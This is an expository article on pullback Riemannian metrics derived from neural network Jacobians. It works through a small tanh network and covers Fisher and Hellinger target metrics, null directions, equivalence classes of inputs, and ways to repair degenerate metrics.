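# Pullback metrics from a neural network's Jacobian as a measure of the geometry of its representations

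## Activations, Jacobians and the pullback metric

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it produces for a given input is its activation. The pullback metric measures a small change in the input, or in an activation, by the size of its effect later in the network. For example, one faint alteration of a picture may change an image classifier's output a lot, while another that changes the pixels just as much has almost no effect. The pullback metric therefore assigns the first alteration a greater length than the second. Because the metric gives lengths in every direction, it also determines angles and areas, and so the local geometry.

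The pullback metric is an old construction in differential geometry that came into machine learning through kernel methods, which classify data after mapping them into a much larger space. Amari and Wu (1999) used it to improve such classifiers in *Improving support vector machine classifiers by modifying kernel functions*, and Burges defined the same metric that year. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) pulled a metric back from a network's output, unit by unit, to define metrics on the network's parameters. *Principles of Riemannian Geometry in Neural Networks* (Hauser and Ray, 2017) gives the general account for the representations inside deep networks.

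### A layer as a map

An activation vector with n entries is a point in n-dimensional space. A layer, or any run of consecutive layers, maps each point in one space to a point in another. The source space is where we make a small change, and the target space is where we look for its effect. The source can be the input space or the activation space of an intermediate layer, and the target can be the activation space of any later layer or the output space.

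One small network will serve as the example from here on. It has two inputs, x and y, and three hidden units with activations

tanh(2x), tanh(y), tanh(x + y).

The function tanh passes through zero with slope 1 and flattens out towards −1 on the left and 1 on the right. The source space is a plane and the target space has three dimensions, so the activation traces out a curved sheet as x and y vary. When x and y are both 0, all three units are 0 too.

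Each unit has a rate of change with respect to each input. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix that holds these rates, with one row for each unit and one column for each input. At the origin its rows are

(2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1).

The first row means that a small increase in x moves the first unit by twice as much, while a small change in y does not move it. If f is the map and p the starting point, then f(p + v) ≈ f(p) + Jv for a small step v, so Jv approximates the resulting movement of the activation. For the step (0.1, 0), Jv is (0.2, 0, 0.1) and the actual movement is (0.197, 0, 0.0997). J is the best linear approximation of the map at p because, for a smooth map, its error shrinks with the square of the step, and no other matrix's error shrinks as fast.

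The Jacobian at p is the best linear approximation only at p. At x = 1, y = 0, the first unit is close to its upper limit, and its row in the Jacobian has shrunk from (2, 0) to about (0.14, 0).

Some networks, such as those that use the common activation function ReLU, are not smooth everywhere. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, leave ReLU layers out of their theory and point to smooth approximations instead. But the kinks form thin boundaries in the input space, and a ReLU network is linear between them, so J exists at almost every point and changes only when the input crosses a boundary.

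### From the Jacobian to the metric

On a flat sheet of paper, a step of a to the right and b upwards has squared length a² + b² everywhere on the sheet. In differential geometry, a metric generalizes this rule by assigning a symmetric matrix M(p) to each point p. The squared length of a small step v at p is then v^T M(p) v, where v^T is the transpose of v, meaning the column v written as a row. If M(p) is the identity matrix everywhere, this is Pythagoras's rule. With other matrices, some directions can count for more than others, and the same step can have different lengths in different places, just as a centimetre on a Mercator map represents fewer kilometres near the pole than at the equator.

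The pullback metric follows in one line. A small step v in the source space becomes the step Jv in the target space. If ordinary Euclidean length applies there, the squared length of Jv is

(Jv)^T (Jv) = v^T J^T J v.

The right-hand side is a squared length for v itself, with the matrix G = J^T J in the middle. G is the pullback metric. If some other metric H applies in the target space, the squared length of Jv is (Jv)^T H (Jv), and the pullback metric becomes

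G = J^T H J.

The metric is called a pullback because it brings the rule for measuring lengths and angles back from the activation space to the space where the steps start. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) describes the inner product of two small steps as the usual dot product taken after both are mapped into the activation space.

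For the three-unit network at the origin, with Euclidean length in the target space, G has the rows

(5, 1), (1, 2).

Each entry of the pullback metric is a dot product between two columns of J, and each column describes how the activation moves when one input changes (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025, *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*).

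- The 5 belongs to x alone. Changing x moves the activation in the direction (2, 0, 1), whose squared length is 4 + 0 + 1.
- The 2 belongs to y alone. Changing y moves the activation in the direction (0, 1, 1), whose squared length is 0 + 1 + 1.
- The 1, which appears twice, is the dot product of (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). It is not zero because the third unit depends on both inputs, so the two movements partly overlap. Steps along x and y are at right angles in the input plane, but their images in the activation space meet at about 72 degrees.

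The overlap affects the length of a step whenever both inputs change. Small steps along (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled by the same factor, have the same length in the input plane, but their squared lengths under G are in the ratio 9 to 5. The first is longer under G because the changes in x and y add at the third unit, whereas in the second they cancel and leave that unit unchanged.

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, write out the metric for any network with one hidden layer, and their formula makes it easy to see where G comes from. Leaving out a factor that averages over the units, it is

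G = the sum over units j of s_j² w_j w_j^T,

where w_j holds the weights going into unit j and s_j is the slope of the activation function at that unit's present input. Every unit contributes its own weight pattern, and the contribution fades as the unit flattens out. At the origin all the slopes are 1, and the three contributions add up to the matrix above. At x = 1, y = 0, the slopes are about 0.07, 1 and 0.42, and G has the rows (0.20, 0.18) and (0.18, 1.18). The squared length of a small step along x has fallen from 5 to 0.20 times its squared size in the input plane. At the origin x was the more influential input, and here y is.

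Changing H changes G even if the network stays the same. Suppose that movement of the third unit matters twice as much as movement of the others, so that H has 1, 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At the origin, G then has the rows (8, 4) and (4, 5). The entry for x has risen from 5 to 8, and the overlap has risen from 1 to 4.

G is built from J, but it is defined entirely on the source space and does not change when the target space is rotated. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (Bond, Özlü and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to use G. In the simplest case, swapping the first and third hidden units of the example swaps the corresponding rows of J but leaves G unchanged. G keeps the length of each step and the angles between steps, but not the direction in which the activation moves.

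### Passing the metric back through several layers

Deep networks chain many maps together, and the chain rule of calculus deals with them. If a first map has Jacobian A and a second has Jacobian B, the two in succession have Jacobian BA. Pulling a metric H back through both gives

G = (BA)^T H (BA) = A^T (B^T H B) A.

The part in brackets is the pullback metric on the middle space. So one can pull the metric back one layer at a time, using each result as the target metric for the layer before. Benfenati and Marta write out the same rule entry by entry, for any target metric and any number of layers.

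The rule also works for maps that come before the network. Suppose both inputs in the example equal a single quantity t, so that x = y = t. The Jacobian of this extra map is the column (1, 1), and pulling G back through it at the origin gives the number 9. A small change in t moves the activation three times as far. Researchers use this when they care more about a variable that determines the input than about the input's raw coordinates. Pellegrino and Chadwick feed points on a circle to a network of three tanh units. The angle determines the point, so their metric is one number for each angle.

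Hauser and Ray set the Euclidean metric at the last hidden layer, just before the classifier, and pull it back to the input. They choose this layer because a well-trained network has already rearranged the data by then. Two inputs of the same class may be far apart as inputs but close together in the last hidden layer, and two inputs of different classes may be close as inputs but far apart in that layer, so distances there are the ones that reflect the task. This choice of H is plausible for a classifier, but the chain rule does not require it.

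Their illustration is a toy network with two units per layer that learns to separate two interleaved spirals. At several data points they draw the set of all small steps that have one fixed length under the metric. In the last layer these sets are circles. Further back they become ellipses, narrow in the directions where a short step is enough to produce the given effect at the end, and long where it takes a bigger one. At the origin of the three-unit network, the steps of length 1 under G form an ellipse that reaches 0.43 from its centre in the narrowest direction, which is close to the x axis, and 0.77 in the widest. (The figures are for the linear approximation. A real step of that size would already be too long for it.)

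### What this measures that straight-line distance does not

At a given point, the metric measures how strongly small changes in different directions affect later layers. Many methods instead compare activations by straight-line, or Euclidean, distance, which does not measure this effect. Bond and colleagues criticize this practice in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. Euclidean distance counts every direction in the space of these numbers equally. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, also takes no account of later layers. But if a decoder estimates depth from these numbers, its output may change a lot when they move in one direction and barely at all when they move equally far in another.

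The same is true of the three-unit network. With y at 0, moving x from 0 to 1 shifts the activation by 1.23, but an equal step from 1 to 2 shifts it by only 0.21, because the units' outputs have flattened out.

Straight-line distance in the target space has a different weakness, which Benfenati and Marta illustrate with a surface bent into a horseshoe. Its two ends are close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. If a network's activations lie on such a surface, two of them can be close in a straight line even though every path of inputs between them produces a long path of activations. The pullback metric gives the length of such a path by adding up its small steps, but G at a single point describes only the immediate surroundings of one activation and gives no information about a distant one.

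The distance over which the metric stays accurate depends on the network. In the example, the metric at the origin predicts a squared movement of 0.05 for a step of 0.1 along x, and the actual value is 0.049. For a step of 1, it predicts 5, but the actual value is 1.5. The metric at the origin can only overestimate the movement in this example, because tanh flattens in every direction away from the origin.

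In *Beyond Local Linearity*, Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) tested how well G predicts an image network's response to perturbations of different sizes. They perturbed images in random directions by increasing amounts, and divided the average squared movement of the network's features by the average that G predicts. The ratio stayed near 1 for small perturbations, as it must. In every trained network they tested, it then rose above 1, peaked and fell again, so G underestimated the response at intermediate sizes. Untrained networks showed no comparable peak. Adversarial training, which teaches a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, moved the peak to perturbations 10 to 30 times larger, mostly because the response predicted by G had dropped about 2000-fold.

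These are averages over directions, so a ratio near 1 could result from overestimates in some directions cancelling underestimates in others. Even so, the rise and fall is large and regular enough to matter in practice. Anyone who wants to use G for steps of a given size has to check its predictions at that size on the network and images they are using, because the step size at which the predictions start to fail depends on both.

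## Choosing the two spaces and the target metric

To define a pullback metric G = J^T H J for a network, a researcher must choose a source space, a target space and a target metric H. The two spaces together fix the Jacobian J. The source space determines which changes G measures, the target space determines where in the network it measures their effects, and H determines how large each effect is. Researchers who choose differently measure different things, so their results may differ even for the same network.

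Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) argue in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that no metric on a language model's activations is canonical, but that the pullback is a canonical way to get one from a target space whose geometry the researcher already trusts.

### The source space

The most obvious source space is the raw input. For an image classifier, G then has one row and one column for each pixel value. It measures the effect of any small change to the image, which suits the study of adversarial attacks because an attacker may change any pixel.

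Text is discrete, but a language model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, its embedding, which can vary continuously. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) uses the embeddings of all the tokens in a user's message as the source and holds the rest of the prompt fixed.

A researcher who knows what varies in the data can use those variables instead. Brandon and colleagues train some of their networks on inputs that depend on two angles, θ₁ and θ₂. The network receives four numbers, the cosine and sine of each angle. With these four numbers as the source, G is a 4 × 4 table. With the angles as the source it is a 2 × 2 table with the rows

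(∂₁z · ∂₁z, ∂₁z · ∂₂z), (∂₂z · ∂₁z, ∂₂z · ∂₂z),

where z is the hidden activation and ∂₁z is its derivative with respect to θ₁. The entries have the same meaning as those for x and y in the three-unit network, so this table answers the question of how the layer encodes the two angles. But the researcher must know the variables and be able to vary them smoothly, which is easy in a synthetic task and usually impossible for a collection of photographs.

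The source can also be an inner layer. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the activation at one layer of a language model and measures how changing it affects the predicted next token. This effect is what matters for steering, which means altering activations while the model runs.

### Directions that the data never take

In the task with two angles, each cosine–sine pair lies on a circle, and the data only move around the two circles. A step that takes a pair from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0) leaves its circle, so no change in the angles can produce it. The 4 × 4 version of G still assigns this step a length, but the 2 × 2 version covers only changes in the two angles.

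The same thing happens with images on a much larger scale. Natural images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, and many researchers model that part as a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, the data manifold. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) explains that the manifold's tangent space at an image contains the small changes that keep the image natural. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) uses a projection matrix P to split a step v into a part Pv along the manifold and a part (I − P)v perpendicular to it. If P is known, the matrix PGP measures the length of only the part along the manifold.

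Perpendicular directions are a problem because training may never have shaped the network's response to them. Suppose every training example for the three-unit network had y = 0. Gradient descent changes each weight on y in proportion to y, so these weights would keep their random initial values, and the entry for y in G would depend on them. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) describes a more general result by Melamed and colleagues. If the data lie in a linear subspace, a trained network's gradients outside it are large and barely differ from their initial values. Real data do not lie exactly in a subspace, but the mechanism is plausible wherever the data hardly vary in some direction.

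*Pullback Bundles and the Geometry of Learning* (2023) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that because data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, most input directions will barely affect the output and only those tangent to the manifold will matter much. This does not follow, because the manifold hypothesis describes the data and does not constrain how a network responds to inputs unlike any in the data. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* also reports that good generalisation alone does not align an image classifier's gradients with the manifold.

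One can also use the network to choose the directions. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) computes a matrix of this kind on a classifier's input space and moves only in directions perpendicular to those with zero length. These directions trace a low-dimensional surface through the dataset. Some points on the surface are not in the dataset, so it is at best a rough substitute for the data manifold.

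Inner layers have the same problem. In the three-unit network, the inputs reach only a two-dimensional sheet in a three-dimensional activation space. At the origin, the sheet is tangent to (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The direction (1, 2, −2) is perpendicular to both, so no small change of input moves the activation that way. Someone who edits the activation directly can still move it in that direction, and the edit will affect later layers.

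Cavanagh and colleagues measured something similar in two small language models. They gradually replaced one token with another by moving along the straight line between the two embeddings, through points that belong to no token. Under their pullback metric, the typical length of the same small step was greater in the middle of the line than at the ends, by a factor of about 1.6 in Qwen3-0.6B and about 4 in GPT-2 small. So a path between two ordinary messages can get much of its length from inputs that the model never receives in normal use.

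Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, define a different kind of metric that deals with unusual places directly. It multiplies the identity matrix by

1 / (αe^(−E(h)) + β),

where e^(−E(h)) is proportional to how common the activation h is, and α and β are positive constants. All directions count equally at any one point, but paths through regions with few activations become long. This metric is not a pullback, and it contains no information about later layers. They set it beside the flat Euclidean metric and an output pullback, to which they add a small multiple of the identity so that every direction has some length.

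For studying how a network represents its data, the safest source space is a set of task variables or the directions tangent to the data. For an attack or a steering experiment, including all directions makes more sense, because the person intervening can use any of them.

### The target space

When the target is the next layer, G describes what a single layer does to small changes. When the target is a later hidden layer, G describes the combined effect of all the layers in between. When the target is the output distribution, a change has nonzero length only if it affects the prediction.

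Metrics pulled back from the hidden layer and from the output can be quite different. In the task with two angles, each angle lies in one of two half-circles, which stand for true and false, and the network has to compute a logical function such as AND. Brandon and colleagues found that lengths under the metric from the hidden layer were greatest where either angle crosses between its half-circles, while lengths under the metric from the output were greatest where the correct answer changes. For example, if the second angle stands for false, moving the first from false to true can shift the hidden activation a long way, but the answer to AND is still false.

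Oozeer and colleagues argue for using the output as the target space, because two activations that lead to the same output distribution are equivalent in behaviour and should be at distance zero, however far apart they are in a straight line. This argument is convincing for steering, but less so for studying what a layer represents, because a layer can hold information that the current prediction does not use, as with the first angle in the AND task. An output metric gives zero length to changes in such information. The next section discusses how whole directions can have zero length.

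The researcher also has to define the output. Cavanagh and colleagues use the distribution over the first token of the reply, so a change that only affects the reply's second sentence has zero length. Wurgaft and colleagues keep the probabilities of the tokens that matter for their task, such as the seven days of the week, and pool all other tokens into one class. A change that only moves probability among the pooled tokens also has zero length.

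### From Euclidean distance to the Fisher metric

Work on generative models, which turn a short list of numbers called a latent vector into an image or other data, used both Euclidean and Fisher target metrics before the recent work on language models. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) pulled Euclidean distance between images back to the latent space. Straight-line distance between latent vectors was misleading because the vectors for two different digits could be closer together than those for two examples of the same digit. Clustering handwritten digits by the pullback distance instead of the straight-line distance raised the clustering score from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9.

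Their generator also outputs an uncertainty for each pixel, and G has a second term for how fast this uncertainty changes. Because an ordinary generator's uncertainty is arbitrary in regions far from the data, they designed one whose uncertainty grows there, which makes shortest paths tend to follow the data. The metric is reasonable in empty regions only because of this design. The benefit of the pullback also depends on the model. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, found much less distortion in the generators they tested, where straight lines between latent vectors were already close to the shortest paths.

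Euclidean distance is a reasonable choice for pixels, but many networks output probabilities, and equal changes in probability can differ greatly in importance. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 is a minor change, while going from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the chance of the event. The KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q, which is the sum of p_i log(p_i/q_i) over all outcomes i, measures how much they differ. For a yes-or-no event, it is about 16 times as large for the change from 0.01 to 0.02 as for the change from 0.50 to 0.51.

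*Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) uses the Fisher metric as the target metric. The Fisher metric gives the second-order approximation of KL divergence, and using it extended the method to generators that output probabilities over discrete categories, which the earlier theory did not cover.

### The Fisher metric for a softmax output

Language models and most classifiers produce their probabilities with a softmax. Let λ be the activation at the last layer, and let w_i be the weights for token i, which form one row of the unembedding matrix. The probability of token i is

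p_i = exp(w_i · λ) / (sum over j of exp(w_j · λ)).

If A(λ) is the logarithm of the denominator, then log p_i = w_i · λ − A(λ). Now move λ to λ + δ. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is the average fall in log p_i, weighted by the old probabilities, which comes to

KL = A(λ + δ) − A(λ) − w̄ · δ,

where w̄ is the average of the rows w_i under the current prediction.

The gradient of A is w̄. The KL divergence is therefore the height of A above its tangent plane at λ. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, base their geometry of the last layer on this identity, on the grounds that two activations should count as close when they produce similar predictions. For a small δ, the second derivatives of A determine the height:

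KL ≈ ½ δ^T H δ, with H = the sum over i of p_i (w_i − w̄)(w_i − w̄)^T.

This H is the Fisher metric at the last layer, which is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, weighted by each token's current probability. Moving λ in a direction along which the rows of the likely tokens differ a lot shifts probability between those tokens, but if the rows agree along that direction, their scores change by similar amounts and the probabilities barely change. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the same matrix as W^T (diag(p) − pp^T) W, where W is the unembedding matrix.

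To carry this back to an earlier layer, replace δ with Jd, the first-order movement of λ after a step d in the source space. As Wang and colleagues prove,

KL ≈ ½ d^T J^T H J d.

The actual movement of λ differs from Jd by an amount of order |d|². The KL divergence has no first-order term in δ, so this difference affects it only at third order. Under the Fisher pullback, half the squared length of a small step is therefore approximately the KL divergence that the step causes.

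To see this with numbers, add a two-class readout to the three-unit network. The first class has weights (1, 0, 1) and the second has (0, 0, 0). The difference between the two classes' logits, the scores that go into the softmax, is then the sum of the first and third hidden units. At the origin each class has probability 0.5. The average row is (0.5, 0, 0.5), the two rows differ from it by plus and minus (0.5, 0, 0.5), and H has the rows

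(0.25, 0, 0.25), (0, 0, 0), (0.25, 0, 0.25).

Multiplying by the Jacobian on both sides gives

G = 0.25 × the matrix with rows (9, 3), (3, 1).

For a step of 0.1 along x, the predicted KL divergence is ½ × 0.25 × 9 × 0.01 = 0.01125. The step actually raises the logit difference from 0 to 0.297 and the probability of the first class to 0.574, so the true divergence is about 0.0110.

With the hidden layer as the target, the entry for x was 2.5 times the entry for y. Here it is 9 times the entry for y, because the readout does not use the second hidden unit, which depends only on y.

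H also changes with the prediction. At x = 1, y = 0, the first class has probability 0.85 and the entry for x falls from 2.25 to 0.04. Most of this fall comes from J, because the hidden units flatten out, but a factor of about 2 comes from H, which shrinks as the prediction approaches certainty. A short Fisher length can therefore mean that the network barely responds to a change, or that its prediction was already nearly certain.

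### The Gauss–Newton matrix

The theory of neural network training uses the same kind of matrix. The matrix of second derivatives of a loss with respect to a network's parameters is the sum of two terms. One is J^T H_L J, where H_L contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's output. The other depends on the second derivatives of the network itself, and dropping it gives the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, explains why this matrix often works better in training than the full one. Negative curvature can lead an optimizer to take huge, useless steps, and the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix never implies negative curvature when the loss is convex.

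Wang and colleagues show that the Fisher pullback G is this matrix with the parameters replaced by the activation at one layer. The loss for a correct token i is −log p_i, which equals A(λ) − w_i · λ. Since w_i · λ is linear in λ, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to λ equal H whichever token is correct. Away from the kinks in a ReLU network, the dropped part is zero, so G is exactly the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input.

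### Hellinger distance

Some papers use Hellinger distance in place of KL divergence. It compares the square roots of the probabilities:

d_H(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2.

The squares of these square roots add up to 1, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere. Hellinger distance is proportional to the straight-line distance between two such points, so Wurgaft and colleagues can use ordinary Euclidean tools to fit smooth curves through a model's output distributions.

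The choice between Hellinger and Fisher hardly matters for small steps, because the two versions of G differ only by a constant factor. *Pullback Bundles and the Geometry of Learning* derives the Fisher metric as exactly four times the metric that comes from the square roots of the probabilities. The squared Hellinger distance for a small step is therefore about a quarter of the KL divergence, as in the worked example, where the values are 0.0027 and 0.0110. The choice matters for large changes, since Hellinger distance never exceeds 1 while KL divergence has no upper limit.

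Neither measure accounts for what the tokens mean. Moving a little probability from Monday to Tuesday has the same length as moving it from Monday to Friday if Tuesday and Friday start out equally likely.

### Does the target metric matter in practice?

The Fisher metric has a theoretical advantage for probabilities. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) cites the result that it is the only metric, up to scale, that is invariant under sufficient statistics, meaning summaries that keep all the information an outcome carries about its distribution. Suppose that whenever a model outputs "grey", a coin toss decides between the spellings "grey" and "gray". This adds an outcome but no information. A change of c in the word's probability becomes a change of c/2 in the probability of each spelling. The word's contribution to the squared Euclidean length therefore halves, while its contribution to the squared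 Fisher length stays the same. This is a good reason to use the Fisher metric once predictions are the target, but choosing predictions as the target needs a separate justification.

Cavanagh and colleagues compared the options. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 variants of each by replacing a single token. For each pair of versions of a message, they calculated several distances, then checked how closely each distance's ranking of the pairs matched the ranking by KL divergence between the model's predictions, averaged over both directions. They evaluated the metric either at one of the two versions or at several points along the straight line between them, adding up the lengths. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

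| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B, one version | Qwen3-0.6B, along the line | GPT-2 small, one version | GPT-2 small, along the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pullback of Euclidean metric on probabilities | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Pullback of angle between probability vectors | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Pullback of Fisher metric | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

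Using any pullback made much more difference than the choice of H. The Fisher version beat the Euclidean one by only 0.03 to 0.05, and the comparison favored it because the benchmark was KL divergence, which the Fisher metric approximates.

They also ran the comparison with the last hidden activation as the target and Euclidean distance between these activations as the reference. The Euclidean pullback then did best in Qwen3-0.6B, but only narrowly. In GPT-2 small, it was clearly ahead of the angular version along the line (0.79 against 0.73) and slightly behind it in one version (0.32 against 0.34). On these two small models, choosing H to match the quantity one wants to predict helped modestly, but the results do not show that one target metric is best for every purpose.

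## Directions that have no length

At the origin of the two-class example, the Fisher pullback is 0.25 times the matrix with rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). The squared length of a small step (a, b) is therefore 0.25 × (3a + b)², so a step along (1, −3) has zero length. This step raises the first hidden unit as much as it lowers the third, and the readout adds the two, so the logit difference stays the same.

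A direction with zero length is a null direction. If J is the Jacobian of the whole map to the output, and H gives every change of output a positive length, the null directions are the solutions of Jv = 0. When the output is the logit difference, J is the single row (3, 1), and (1, −3) is a null direction because its product with J is 3 − 3 = 0. A Riemannian metric must give every step a positive length, so mathematicians call a pullback metric with null directions degenerate or singular.

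To first order, a step along a null direction does not change the network's output, but whether a direction is null depends on which layer is the target. The step along (1, −3), for example, lowers the activation of the second hidden unit, which the readout does not use. If the hidden layer is the target and length there is Euclidean, the squared length of (1, −3) is 17, compared with 10 in the input plane.

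### Where null directions come from

Null directions often arise because the target space has fewer dimensions than the input space. A smooth map from n dimensions to m < n has at least n − m independent null directions at every point. In *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, Benfenati and Marta (2024) count 774 null directions for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, by subtracting its ten classes from its 784 pixels. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, the number is at least 775, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only nine independent ways.

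The vision transformers that Bond and colleagues study can have about 197,000 numbers in one layer's activation. Even if the target is a depth map with some 50,000 values, about three quarters of the directions must have zero length.

Language models also have null directions, despite their large vocabularies. GPT-2 small assigns probabilities to about 50,000 tokens, but its prediction of the next token depends on the input only through the activation at the last layer, which has 768 entries. A message of 20 tokens has 20 × 768 = 15,360 embedding entries, so at least 14,592 independent directions in the space of its embeddings are null.

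A network can also discard information when the output space has enough dimensions to preserve it. Many language models rescale the final activation to a standard size before computing the logits, so lengthening that activation without changing its direction has almost no effect on the logits.

### Inputs with the same output

A null direction describes the map at only one point. The function x² has slope zero at x = 0, so an infinitesimal step from there has no length under the pullback metric, yet moving any finite distance either way raises the output. To find inputs with the same output, one has to follow a path whose direction is null at every point.

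In the two-class example, the output stays constant along the straight line from the origin in the direction (1, −3). On this line the first and third units are tanh(2x) and tanh(−2x), which cancel exactly at every x. The constant-output path from (1, 0) is curved. The null direction there is about (1, −1.34), and a single step of that size lowers the probability of the first class from 0.849 to 0.829. Taking the step in two halves and recalculating the null direction in between gives 0.842. Smaller steps would stay closer to 0.849.

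Benfenati and Marta built a general theory on this. They define the distance between two points as the length of the shortest path between them (strictly, the greatest lower bound on such lengths). Under a pullback metric, a path is exactly as long as its image in the output space, so it has zero length only if the output is constant along it. The points at distance zero from an input form its equivalence class and all produce the same output.

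For a linear map, the classes are parallel lines, planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts. Benfenati and Marta give the example of a map from three dimensions to two with rows (1, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 5). Its only null direction is (8, 1, −5), and every class is a line in that direction. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) has a non-linear example in which the classes are curves.

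Two inputs can have the same output and still be a nonzero distance apart. For example, −1 and 1 have the same square, but any path between them passes through numbers with other squares. The distance between two inputs is zero only if a continuous path of inputs with the same output connects them.

### Tracing the classes in transformers

*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to explore the inputs of transformers with two algorithms. SiMEC is designed to stay within an equivalence class, and SiMExp is designed to leave it. Both start from the embeddings of an image or text and repeat the following steps.

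1. Run the model and compute the Jacobian J of its output probabilities with respect to the embeddings.
2. Pull back the Euclidean metric on the output to get G = J^T J.
3. Decompose G into eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the squared length of a unit step along it.
4. Choose an eigenvector at random, from those with eigenvalue zero for SiMEC and from those with non-zero eigenvalues for SiMExp.
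5. Move along it by η times the square root of the ratio of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue to the largest. The researcher sets η to make the steps longer or shorter.

After 1000 rounds, the algorithm moves any out-of-range embedding values back to values the embedding layer could produce. A decoder can then turn the embeddings back into an image or text. Step 4 chooses at random because following every null direction from every point is impractical. For MNIST, Benfenati and Marta calculate that doing so would produce 2^7740 points after ten rounds.

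The team trained one vision transformer on MNIST and another on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also used two pretrained versions of the language model BERT. One detects hate speech, and the other fills in a masked word in sentences from WinoBias, a dataset for testing gender bias. The algorithms changed every patch of each image, but in text they changed only the token that mattered most to the prediction.

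The table shows the average probability of the class the model originally predicted and, for η = 10, how many times per 1000 rounds two classes swapped places in the model's ranking.

| Data | Probability, SiMEC | Probability, SiMExp | Swaps, SiMEC | Swaps, SiMExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.983 | 0.844 | 0.07 | 11.91 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.878 | 0.705 | 0.12 | 18.70 |
| Hate speech | 0.884 | 0.439 | 0 | 3.64 |
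| WinoBias | 0.610 | 0.503 | 0 | 3.25 |

SiMEC kept the original prediction almost unchanged on all four datasets. The top prediction would never change within a true equivalence class, so the few changes on the image datasets must come from numerical error, including the error from taking finite steps. SiMExp clearly changed the output, but large changes required the longer steps. With η = 1, it never changed the top prediction on MNIST or WinoBias.

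Benfenati and colleagues also found both algorithms more effective than a baseline that moves along the gradient and adds random noise perpendicular to it. This was an easy test for SiMEC, because a step along the gradient necessarily changes the output.

In one CIFAR10 example, SiMExp altered a picture of a cat until the model classified it as a dog, although it still looked like a cat to a person. So people may not notice a change along a direction with non-zero length. The experiments provide less evidence about how varied the inputs in one equivalence class can be. From one round to the next, the decoded inputs changed by only 0.002 on average under SiMEC, compared with 0.083 under SiMExp. Most points in an embedding space also correspond to no text, so a large equivalence class there may contain few different sentences or only one.

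### Repairing a degenerate metric

Many calculations need a metric without null directions, because a matrix G with a null direction has no inverse and its determinant is zero. The magnification factor is then also zero, even if the network responds strongly to changes in every other direction. There are several ways to repair this, all with drawbacks.

One solution is to merge each equivalence class into a single point. Benfenati and Marta prove that, for smooth networks whose weight matrices have full rank, the merged space is smooth and has a true distance. In the two-class example, the plane becomes a line with one point for each probability. Merging adds nothing arbitrary, but it erases every difference within a class, including the changes to the second hidden unit. It is also hard to do in a large network because it requires coordinates for the merged space.

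An easier method is to leave G as it is and multiply only its non-zero eigenvalues. At the origin of the example, the eigenvalues are 2.5 and 0, so the determinant is zero but the product of the non-zero eigenvalues is 2.5. Its square root, 1.58, is the factor by which the network stretches a small step in the direction whose eigenvalue is not zero. Researchers have measured volume this way in a trained ResNet, an image classifier (see "How training changes local lengths and areas"). However, the number of non-zero eigenvalues may vary from point to point. The product then describes a length at one point and an area or volume at another, and comparing them makes little sense.

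The most convenient fix is to replace G with G + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. This raises every eigenvalue by ε, so the matrix has an inverse. Bond and colleagues add this term to their metric and note that it does not change which directions have the greatest length. Some steering methods also need such a term (see "Testing the metric by intervening on activations").

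But εI is a Euclidean metric, and in the null directions it supplies all of the length. A researcher who chose the pullback because Euclidean length ignores the network's behaviour is therefore using Euclidean length again in those directions. Each contribution is small, but they add up over a long path. Suppose ε is 0.01 in the two-class example. Moving in a straight line from the origin to (10, −30) doesn't change the prediction, but the line now has length 0.1 × 31.6 = 3.16. That is longer than the Fisher distance between complete certainty of one class and complete certainty of the other, which is π, or about 3.14. A small ε is harmless for short steps, but anyone who measures long paths should check how much of their length comes from εI.

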